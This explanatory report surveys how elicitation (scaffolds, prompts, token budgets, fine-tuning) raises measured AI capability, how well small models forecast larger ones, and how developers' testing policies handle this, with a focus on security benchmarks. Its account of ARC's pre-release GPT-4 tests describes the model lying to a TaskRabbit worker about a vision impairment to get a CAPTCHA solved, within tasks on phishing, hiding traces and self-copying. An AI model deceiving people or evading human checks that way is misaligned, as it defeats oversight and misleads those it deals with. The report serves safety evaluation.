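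Most of the methods whose benefit could be converted into a compute-equivalent gain had gains above 5, meaning they improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. But the gains varied by task. A model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a translation system beat the much larger GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions, but did not improve significantly in translation. A large compute-equivalent gain can also mean that extra training compute does little to improve results on a particular test.

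The figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, before developers built some of the methods, such as step-by-step reasoning, into their own training.

### What outsiders add to a trained model

METR (2024) measured how much of the improvement comes from the developer and how much an outside team can add. It tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including repairing servers, building simple web services and answering difficult science questions with a browser. Each agent (a model in a scaffold that lets it act) could use up to 500,000 tokens per task.

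METR tested two versions of GPT-4 in a simple scaffold. The version without post-training succeeded 5 percent of the time, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30 percent of the time. Both had the same tasks, token limit and scaffold, except for a prompt adjusted for the version without post-training. OpenAI's post-training thus added about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold. METR left GPT-4 Turbo out of the comparison because it probably came from a different pretraining run.

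METR then tried to raise the 30 percent success rate. It reworded the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two open-source agents did worse than METR's simplest agent when using the same model.

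The first gain is probably overstated, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained version. The second may be understated, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's API and did not train the acting model on human demonstrations. Someone with access to the weights might have added more than eight points.

Scaffolds have improved since then, and some readers of METR's results suspected that its own scaffolds were lowering models' scores. In February, METR (2026) tested this against two commercial coding agents. It measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in a simple METR scaffold, and that of GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in a more elaborate METR scaffold. Each comparison used the same model, tasks and token budget. When METR recalculated the results from many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat the METR scaffold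 in 50.7 percent of resamples and Codex did so in 14.5 percent, so neither commercial product was detectably better than METR's scaffolds.

This is some of the best evidence that a better-known scaffold doesn't necessarily get more out of a model, though it covers only two pairs. The commercial products are mostly for people who check the work as it goes along, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help even though no user was present. METR thought minor changes to the prompts might help moderately. It did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained specially for Codex.

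Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found larger differences in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports accuracy and cost for 18 models on several benchmarks, often in more than one scaffold. Most scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark beat the leaderboard's general-purpose one. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. On one set of scientific tasks, the specialized scaffold consistently raised accuracy and lowered cost, but on GAIA, a test of general assistant work, changing the scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

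The general-purpose scaffold makes a model take every action by writing Python code, so a model that does this badly has more to gain from switching scaffolds. A specialized scaffold may also work only on the benchmark it was built for. Gundlach and colleagues call the analysis, which Claude Opus carried out under their guidance, a first pass.

### Tests that did not let the model work properly

The largest gain from a scaffold came after a very restrictive first test. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) is a set of security tests from Meta. Some of these gave a model a program with a memory error and asked for an input that would trigger it. The model had to reply with only the answer, without writing out any reasoning. None of the models did very well, and Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the models were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in their present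 state.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically difficult. Their scaffold, Naptime, let a model reason at length, browse the code, run scripts, use a debugger and have its answer checked, with up to 16 steps per attempt. They reported that the top score, out of a maximum of 1.00, rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflow tasks and from 0.24 to 0.76 on advanced memory corruption. Models had 20 attempts at each task for the later scores, but only one for the earlier scores.

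Naptime did improve GPT-4 Turbo's results on buffer overflows. With a single attempt, the model scored 0.02 when Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's test and 0.71 with Naptime. The tasks were the same, though Naptime used much more computing per attempt. Repeating Meta's prompt 20 times raised the score only to 0.20, and all of that came from partial solutions.

On the memory corruption tests, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16 in Meta's paper, not the 0.24 given in the headline comparison. Detecting crashes more reliably raised its score to 0.32 without Naptime, and it scored 0.36 on one attempt with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand also found and removed an easy solution to some tasks that the designers hadn't intended. GPT-4 Turbo then scored 0.26 without Naptime and 0.32 with it on one attempt. On 20 attempts, it scored 0.32 without Naptime and 0.55 with it, the latter well short of the announced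 0.76.

Naptime barely improved the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on buffer overflows, which with 20 attempts was 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand thought weaker models struggled to use several tools together. But their own prompt had also lacked an explicit instruction to find and exploit a vulnerability. Adding one raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts from 0.26 to 0.72, so even a test that improved on Meta's had greatly underestimated this model.

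Scores on the InterCode-CTF exercises also rose a long way, but here the models and tasks changed too. Capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises are security puzzles in which a player has to find a hidden piece of text, and these come from a contest for high school students. *InterCode* (2023) introduced them as an AI benchmark. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) lists the results of successive projects:

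- the original InterCode test, 40 of 100 tasks;
- Google DeepMind, 24 of 81;
- EnIGMA, an agent with specialised interactive tools, 72 of 100;
- the paper's own agent, 81 of 85, with up to five attempts per task.

The projects did not all use the same model, so the rise from 40 to 95 percent can't measure the elicitation gap of any of them. The last agent was also tested on 15 fewer tasks. If it had failed all 15, its score would be 81 percent. If the 40 tasks solved in the original test were all among the remaining 85, the original score on those would be 47 percent. A large gain would remain in either case, but the totals don't show how much of it came from better scaffolding, extra attempts or a better model.

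*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) partly separates the effect of better methods from that of a newer model. It first tests a purpose-built agent with GPT-4 Turbo, then runs OpenAI's o1-preview on the InterCode-CTF tasks that remained unsolved. The new solutions may overstate the benefit of the newer model, because GPT-4 Turbo might have solved some of those tasks on a second attempt. On a separate set of 200 exercises, the purpose-built agent solved 18, compared with 8 for an earlier baseline, but that was still only 9 percent of the set.

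### Spending more on each task

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They kept the model and tasks fixed and varied how an attacker might use a small budget. They tested the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder on InterCode-CTF, excluding 10 unsolvable tasks, using 54 for development and keeping 36 for the final test. The model solved an average of 58 percent of the test tasks on one attempt.

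They then gave the attacker eight hours of computing time on an H100, a specialised AI chip, which cost less than $36. The attacker could try repeatedly, allow more steps per attempt, rewrite the prompt after each failure, fine-tune the model on its own successes, or redesign the scaffold. The same model did the rewriting and redesigning, with no help from experts or a stronger model.

Rewriting the prompt worked best, and the highest score was above 81 percent, a relative gain of more than 40 percent over the baseline. That is a little over eight more of the 36 tasks. The gain includes the benefit of retrying, because the baseline allowed one attempt and the later score counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

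Whether this is a fair comparison depends on the target. An attacker examining a file on their own computer can retry as often as they like, but a login page may lock an account after several failures. An attacker who gets only one attempt has to improve the agent beforehand. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning on just 33 successful runs improved results on the test tasks, although training for longer made the model's attempts less varied. This preparation tends to take more computing than retrying, so a small budget helps less against a target that allows only one attempt.

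An agent can also use its budget on one long attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, worked with the security company Irregular on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports results with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. For about 8 percent of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The average run cost about $10, and every run cost less than $60. The models and tasks stayed the same, so the comparison directly shows what a lower limit would have missed.

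AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens would therefore add about as many points as going from 2.5 to 5 million, but would use ten times as many extra tokens. Newer models gained more than older ones. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If attempts cost $10 each and one in 20 succeeds, a success costs $200, which many attackers who can recognise a successful result could afford.

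AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later report, explains why a low token limit can be especially misleading for difficult tasks. Agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so they run out of tokens first on the longest tasks. For the best recent models, AISI estimated that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80 percent time horizon on security tasks (the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time) from about 2 hours to 14. AISI has said elsewhere that the longest task in its security suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is probably an extrapolation.

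The effect extends to software engineering, where increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised test performance by about 25 percent. But on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

In its February 2026 tests, METR also found that raising Claude Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the model's preliminary time horizon. This does not necessarily conflict with the gains AISI measured in software, because METR's smaller budget was already near the top of the range in which AISI had measured them.

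Two tests with the same token limit may still give a model unequal chances to succeed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave agents 5 to 30 million tokens and summarised each agent's earlier work when it became too long to keep in full. It also allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of a test that accepts one answer.

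| Model and test | First score | Later score | What changed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 195 agent tasks | 5% | 30% | OpenAI's post-training; same tasks and token limit | Not stated |
| Post-trained GPT-4, same tasks | 30% | 38%, not significant | Prompts, tools and choice of actions; same token limit | About twice the tokens per step |
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows | 0.02 | 0.71 | Reasoning and tools; same tasks, one attempt each | Not stated |
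| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected memory tasks | 0.26 | 0.32 | Reasoning and tools; same tasks, one attempt each | Not stated |
| Several models, InterCode-CTF | 40 of 100 | 81 of 85 | Models, agents, tasks and number of attempts | Not stated |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, 36 InterCode-CTF tasks | 58% | Above 81% | Prompt rewriting and repeated attempts; same tasks | Under $36 |
| Recent models, AISI security tasks | Score at 10 million tokens | About 8% more tasks solved | Limit raised to 50 million tokens; same tasks | About $10 per run |
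| Claude Opus 4.5, time horizon | METR scaffold | No detectable gain | Claude Code; same tasks and token budget | Up to 8 million tokens in both |
| GPT-5, time horizon | METR scaffold | No detectable gain | Codex; same tasks and token budget | Up to 16 million tokens in both |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, time horizon | Score at 8 million tokens | Barely changed | Limit raised to 32 million tokens | Up to four times the tokens |

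### How far the gains generalise

A large improvement is more likely to be published than a failed attempt to find one, so the typical gain is probably smaller than the best-known examples suggest. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from papers that mostly introduced successful methods. Even METR, which published its small gain from scaffolding, warned that its choice of tasks in 2024 could exaggerate the differences between agents. It had kept some groups of tasks only if an agent using GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least one task in the group. METR's 2026 comparison found no major improvement, and neither did earlier trials of Claude Code and Codex with other models.

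Easy tests create the opposite problem. Once GPT-4 Turbo had scored 1.00 on buffer overflows, a better method could not raise its score, although it might have helped with harder tasks. Newer tests are reaching the same limit. AISI reports success rates near 100 percent on its longest security tasks for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, even with only 2.5 million tokens. A developer who raises the token budget on such a test and sees no gain has learned very little about what the model could do with more tokens.

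Success on exercises may also not carry over to real attacks. *CTFusion* (2026) compared agents on a fixed set of past exercises and in live contests. The best model on the fixed set, GPT-4.1, succeeded about 17 percent of the time on average, while success rates in the live contests were low throughout. The paper concludes that fixed benchmarks substantially inflate success rates. The models ranked in the same order in both settings, however, so the old exercises were still useful for comparing them. Glazunov and Brand also note that each of their own tasks contained a flaw and showed the model where to supply an input, whereas a security researcher spends much of the time finding out where to look.

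AISI has tried to make its own repeat tests more reliable. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes its checklist for researchers. They set a suitable baseline, run a pilot study and prevent test material from leaking into the development of a method. They also look for obvious failures, check that tools work, and try prompting techniques that might help. These checks would catch some of the faults in the comparisons above, such as a first test that gives the model no room to reason.

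Under the protocol, researchers record failed methods as well as successful ones, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the work. AISI also uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different skills, knowledge and computing resources.

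## Predicting larger models from smaller ones

A model's zero-shot score is a lower bound on what better elicitation can get from the same weights, but not on what a larger model can do, because the larger model has new weights. Training adjusts all of those weights to predict text better, which doesn't guarantee that the larger model will match the smaller one's score on a particular test. This is true even though a larger network could in principle copy a smaller one by leaving its extra parameters idle. The expectation that a larger model will do at least as well therefore rests on an observed pattern that has exceptions, and how far ahead anyone can project that pattern depends on the task.

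### GPT-2's four sizes on LAMBADA

Radford and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 on LAMBADA, the last-word test, without fine-tuning. Their results are enough to reconstruct the forecast a developer could have made in 2019. (The parameter counts are the paper's own, slightly lower than those OpenAI later gave.)

| Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy | Gain per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 45.99% | – |
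| 345 million | 55.48% | 6.1 points |
| 762 million | 60.12% | 4.1 points |
| 1,542 million | 63.24% | 3.1 points |

Going from 117 to 345 million parameters is log2(345/117), or 1.56, doublings, so the 9.49-point gain works out to 6.1 points per doubling. Performance kept improving with size, but the gain per doubling shrank.

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is 6.8 doublings beyond the largest GPT-2. The forecast for it depends heavily on how one continues the series:

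| Assumption | Forecast for 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the average gain so far, 4.6 points | 95% |
| Each doubling adds the latest gain, 3.1 points | 84% |
| Each doubling removes 8% of the remaining errors, as the last one did | 79% |
| Each doubling adds three-quarters as much as the one before | 71% |

Brown and colleagues reported a zero-shot score of 76.2 percent for GPT-3 on LAMBADA. Radford and colleagues had described performance across their tasks as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of model size brings the same gain. That rule would have predicted a LAMBADA score 19 percentage points too high. The other three rules allow for the slowdown in gains. All are defensible readings of four data points, but their predictions differ by as much as 13 percentage points.

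The comparison is also inexact because the two teams may have scored their models differently. GPT-2 scored 63.24 percent with the filter for common words and 52.66 percent without it. Brown and colleagues mention such filters as an earlier, partial remedy but don't report using one. If they used none, GPT-3's like-for-like gain was about 23.5 points, not 13.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) cites an estimate that 57 percent of the LAMBADA test examples were in GPT-3's training data, and suggests that this may have given the model an unfair advantage. Brown and colleagues had analysed the overlap and judged its effect negligible.

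GPT-3 and its smaller versions form a cleaner series. The zero-shot score rose by 2.4 points per doubling of parameters between 2.7 and 6.7 billion, but by only 1.0 between 13 and 175 billion. These scores don't show how better prompts would change accuracy. Fill-in-the-blank prompts with several solved examples cut the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7 to 22.0 percent but raised the largest model's to 86.4 percent, so anyone who had tried them only on the smallest model would have given up on them.

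Scores can dip slightly even in a series of models that improves regularly with size. In the Children's Book Test, a model chooses which of ten words fills a gap in a story. Between the 762-million-parameter and 1,542-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, accuracy on common nouns fell from 93.45 to 93.30 percent, while accuracy on names rose from 88.0 to 89.05 percent. The 0.15-point fall could easily be chance, and there was little room left to improve, but it still shows that a smaller model's score is not a guaranteed minimum for a larger one.

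### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Researchers can predict a larger model's pretraining loss very well from smaller models. Pretraining loss is the average of −log p over a body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) shows that the loss falls along a power law, a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Brown and colleagues extended the line by two more orders of magnitude of compute and found only small deviations.

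Particular abilities can behave quite differently. Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a seasonal average and a single task to one day's weather. Their examples come from models of 2020 to 2022 and are now history, but they are a good record of what small models failed to foretell:

- GPT-3 versions with less than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion version got 8 percent and the 175-billion version 80 percent.
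- On MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, DeepMind's Gopher models with less than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 percent, where guessing gives 25. The 280-billion version scored 60.
- Google's program-writing models improved very little over two orders of magnitude in size. Then the share of generated programs that solved their problem rose from 6 to 13 percent between 68 and 138 billion parameters.

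*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It lists more than 20 such abilities, which appear at sizes from 40 million to 540 billion parameters. One of them shows how a developer can mistake the cause of a failure. Given one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers, Brown and colleagues, suspected the model's left-to-right design and suggested trying a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same left-to-right design and about eight times the training compute.

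For tasks like these, extending a flat line gives a forecast that is much too low.

### Does the jump come from the scoring?

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that emergent abilities might be a mirage. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their argument is that as models grow, scores on all-or-nothing metrics such as exact match jump sharply, while the probabilities a model gives to individual tokens improve smoothly.

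The addition scores illustrate this. Suppose an answer has four digits and a model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. Then

exact-match accuracy = q^4

An accuracy of 1 percent corresponds to a per-digit accuracy q of about 0.32, GPT-3's 8 percent to 0.53, and its 80 percent to 0.95. Measured by q, the improvement looks much less sudden. The calculation is rough, since some sums have three digits and carrying makes the digits depend on one another. But a developer who had measured per-digit accuracy in the small models would probably have had some warning.

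Wei, Tay and colleagues had already seen part of this. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, the probability that small models gave to the right answers rose steadily with size, while their scores stayed close to chance. They had already argued that this doesn't predict the size at which the score will jump. They also pointed to jumps on classification tasks, where a model picks one label, so small errors can't build up over a long answer.

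Smooth metrics can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option, so lower is better. On a four-option test whose correct answers are evenly spread across the options, a model that always puts full confidence in option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25 percent gets 0.75, though neither model's probabilities depend on the question. A Brier score may therefore improve steadily because a model is becoming less overconfident, before it has learned the subject.

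Snell, Wallace and colleagues still found sudden improvement on MMLU and another multiple-choice test after switching to a continuous, probability-based metric (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024). They add that in many policy-relevant settings, the outcome people care about is all-or-nothing. For example, a program written to break into a computer either works or doesn't.

Schaeffer's argument is therefore more useful as advice on what to measure than as reassurance that nothing sudden will happen. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen metrics remove only some of the irregularity. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published data and found that a linear law relating loss to task performance, after a suitable transformation, fitted closely only 39 percent of the time. Seemingly harmless changes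 to the set-up could change the trend completely.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which performance falls as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that it drew 99 submissions. Eleven won third prizes, and none met the standard for a first or second. The models tested spanned five orders of magnitude of training compute. People agreed with the official answers at least 98 percent of the time.

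In one winning task, a model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelling such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the error, while larger ones corrected it more often. McKenzie and colleagues think larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. In another task, the prompt describes several bets where the good ideas paid off and the bad ones lost, followed by a bet whose result was a matter of luck. Larger models were more likely to be misled by the earlier examples into judging the last bet by its result.

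In such cases the lower score doesn't mean the larger model is less capable. For example, a model that corrects a spelling mistake it was supposed to copy is probably better at English than one that copies it.

Many of the trends soon reversed in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times the compute of any model in the contest. As size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. They speculate that each task contains an easier task that distracts from the intended one. In this account, small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the easier task, and large models can ignore it and do the intended one.

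The recovery was often incomplete, with the largest model still no better than the smallest. But adding one solved example to the prompt turned the four falling trends flat or U-shaped. A developer who sees a dangerous skill decline with size should therefore not assume the decline will continue in a larger model, or even hold under a different prompt.

Performance can also start to fall as models get larger. On a task that tests whether a model obeys an instruction to ignore later instructions, performance first improved with size and then fell.

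More recent models show the same effect on some questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) finds inverse scaling on 3.9 to 11.3 percent of the problems in several standard benchmarks. On those problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48 to 68 percent, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41 to 54 percent. The problems were selected because larger models did worse on them, which probably exaggerates the difference. Larger models may still do better on each benchmark as a whole.

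### Fine-tuning small models to see what large ones will do

When every existing model scores at chance on a task, forecasters have no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues got some information from such models by fine-tuning them. They found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than prompting does, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear in weaker models still. By measuring this shift at several amounts of data, they could estimate how capable a model must be for the ability to appear with almost no data, as when it has only a few examples in its prompt.

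The method has four steps:

1. Take copies of a small model saved at different points in its pretraining. The later copies have a lower loss, so they stand in for a series of models of increasing ability.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of data for the task, often only a few hundred examples at the low end.
3. For each amount of data, plot the score against the pretraining loss. The score stays flat while the loss is high, then starts to rise once the loss has fallen to some value E, the point of emergence.
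4. Fit a curve to the way E moves with the amount of data, and extend it down to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

In symbols, a model with pretraining loss L that has had D fine-tuning examples gets the score

score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

where B is the score at the floor and A is the slope after the ability appears. The point of emergence follows

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

and the data determine A, B, k, α and C together. If the fitted curve gives E = 1.8 for a prompt with five examples, for instance, the forecast is that models will begin to do the task from a prompt once their loss falls below 1.8.

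Snell and colleagues made forecasts from saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open-weight model, and checked them against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. They chose four tasks on which the larger versions had passed the point of emergence: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). On all four, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss value, which was their standard for success.

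They then removed the best of the small copies to see how early the forecast would have worked:

| Task | Furthest successful forecast, as a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 |
| CoLA | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

The GSM8K figure is slightly optimistic, because a forecast made from somewhat better models narrowly failed. None of these figures would have covered the gap between GPT-3 and the PaLM model that beat chance on Word in Context, which took about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

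Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, the APPS programming problems, of which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16 percent. They forecast that the ability to solve these problems would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check the forecast because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion.

The method needs training examples for the task, which may be hard to get if the task is dangerous, and it may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills. Snell and colleagues also don't know why fine-tuning moves the point of emergence. It may speed up a change that more pretraining would also have produced, or bring out an ability the small model already has.

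Fine-tuning a small model helps inform a release decision. If the fine-tuned model does a dangerous task, its performance is a lower bound on what others could do with the same weights. The result is also a warning that a somewhat larger model may do the task from a prompt alone.

### Forecasts for agents

Developers now worry more about agents than about single answers. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast from release dates because developers rarely publish how much compute a model took to train. They first fitted a straight line from release date to a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from that rating to the benchmark score, since a score can't rise above 100 percent.

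The approach was tested on 38 existing models by hiding the later ones. For the leading models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a forecast made directly from the release date. Some test periods were as short as two months, so the result is little evidence of how accurate longer forecasts would be.

In February 2025 they forecast scores for January 2026. The lower forecast assumes a simple scaffold, and the higher one follows the best scaffolds anyone had published:

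| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (security exercises) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | No forecast |

The software forecasts differ by 33 points for models of the same date. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents with the best scaffolds to reach 90 percent around March 2026, and agents with the simple scaffold to reach it in January 2028. On this benchmark, they expected better elicitation to be equivalent to nearly two years of progress in models. A developer that extrapolates from its own simple tests may predict the trend correctly and still greatly underestimate what a skilled outsider will achieve.

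Pimpale and colleagues thought their forecasts might be too low because they had left out the new reasoning models, which use much more computing on each answer. But their SWE-bench Verified forecast for January 2026 was six points higher than 80.9 percent, the best published score when OpenAI published its audit of the benchmark that February. The gap is within the method's typical error.

This isn't a clean test of the forecast, though. The audit found faulty problems and contamination, so an honest agent may not have been able to reach 87 percent, and the 80.9 percent score may itself be too high. The forecast was close to the published score, but that doesn't show how well it predicted skill at repairing software.

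### How far ahead a developer can look

How far ahead a forecast can safely reach depends mainly on whether the existing models have started to improve at the task. If they have, it can reach quite far. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method that predicts the loss on one set of text from the loss on another, up to about 20 times the training compute. Snell and colleagues credit OpenAI with predicting performance on a task across a factor of 1,000, again only after the ability had appeared. These results hold for models that a developer trains in the same way on similar data. A larger model from another developer may differ in both training method and data.

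When every model still scores at chance, the evidence supports predicting ahead by a factor of two in compute, or perhaps four on some tasks, and only with fine-tuning experiments like Snell's. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that the compute for large training runs doubled about every nine months. At that rate, a factor of two gives about nine months' warning and a factor of four about eighteen. The warning may be shorter still, because better post-training can raise scores without more pretraining compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper edge of what models with similar pretraining compute achieve, instead of the average, because post-training makes their performance differ widely. A developer concerned with misuse should do the same, since an attacker will choose the best model available.

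Forecasts that extended a rising line tended to be too high, as with the steeper LAMBADA rules and the SWE-bench forecast. Extending a flat or falling line has produced forecasts that were too low, sometimes by most of the scale, as with three-digit addition. Forecasts that are too low are worse for a release decision, because a developer is most likely to judge a model harmless when it scores near zero on a dangerous task, and a small model's score in that range is least useful for predicting a larger model's.

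## Testing rules since GPT-4 and the fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, outside testers checked whether early versions could copy themselves to new computers and gather resources without human help. They found the model ineffective at this, but they couldn't fine-tune it and never had access to the public version. Over the next two years, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote rules that called for more than an off-the-shelf model's score. In 2025, OpenAI went further and fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful abilities before deciding whether to publish the weights.

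### GPT-4 without fine-tuning

The testers came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model, they connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code. They then gave it tasks that a self-copying system might need to do:

- send a phishing message to a particular person;
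- set up an open-source language model on a new server;
- hide its traces on the server it was using;
- hire people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

GPT-4 could do some of the steps. In one test it asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The worker asked half-jokingly whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker then helped. This success sets a lower bound on GPT-4's ability at that step, but its failure at the whole task doesn't set an upper bound on its ability to complete it.

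OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that fine-tuning for the task could change the result, and that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make a reliable judgement. OpenAI released the model before ARC had done either.

ARC tested different weights from those OpenAI released, which may have mattered as much as the lack of fine-tuning. OpenAI noted that the released model could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems, and that weaknesses in these areas had limited the versions ARC tested.

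METR's later work suggests that more effort might not have changed the result much. In its 2024 tests, METR raised GPT-4's success rate by only eight points, though on different tasks and again without access to the weights. OpenAI also kept GPT-4 on its own servers, so it could still have restricted the model if someone had found a way to make it dangerous.

### Anthropic's budget for elicitation

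Six months later, Anthropic (2023) included elicitation in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy assigned models to AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions at higher levels. A model reached the third level if it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to autonomous replication.

A model also counted as third-level if it could reach either standard with further work costing less than 1 percent of its total training cost. That work could include fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and better prompts, using the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time. This nearly defines latent capability, with a stated budget. For a model that cost $200 million to train, the budget would be $2 million. Most of the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues reviewed in 2023 would have fitted within the limit.

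The rule's weakness is that it ties the budget to the developer's spending, which doesn't limit what an attacker can spend. If a developer trained a model for $5 million, the rule would cover only $50,000 of further work, which a fairly small criminal group could exceed.

The policy also set a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for growth in scale between the tests and the danger threshold. When Anthropic replaced the policy in October 2024, it reviewed its own compliance and found that tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, because existing techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. Anthropic had relied on rough predictions and on its observation that abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale (Anthropic, 2026).

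Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have made it underestimate its models by much, but gave no figures on the page. It may have been right, since the effect of elicitation varies widely between tasks, but the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's buffer overflow tests had shown that a large underestimate was a real risk.

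Another lapse was a three-day delay in one round of testing, which Anthropic said had let its staff improve their elicitation. The company then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The longer interval is reasonable if the extra time goes into better tests, but it also gives outside methods more time to improve between rounds.

### Realistic attackers and later improvements

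The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the 1 percent budget with a description of the attacker. Anthropic had to show that its researchers, given enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers, could not get sufficiently useful results from a model. It had to assume that attackers might steal the weights or get around the safeguards, so it would test versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It also had to do basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often, and it would consider what scaffolding and expert prompting might add.

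To keep a model under the existing precautions, Anthropic had to judge it unlikely to reach a danger threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A technique was widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or a lot of specially built infrastructure. The company added some headroom in case someone stole the model within months of the tests, or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning service. It did not quantify this headroom and said such effects were very difficult to estimate.

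Anthropic also specified when a model needed a new comprehensive test. A test was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which expresses a gain in performance as the extra training compute that would have produced it. A test was also due after six months, because elicitation methods would have improved by then and Anthropic had no better measure of that improvement than calendar time. The officer in charge of the policy could order a test sooner.

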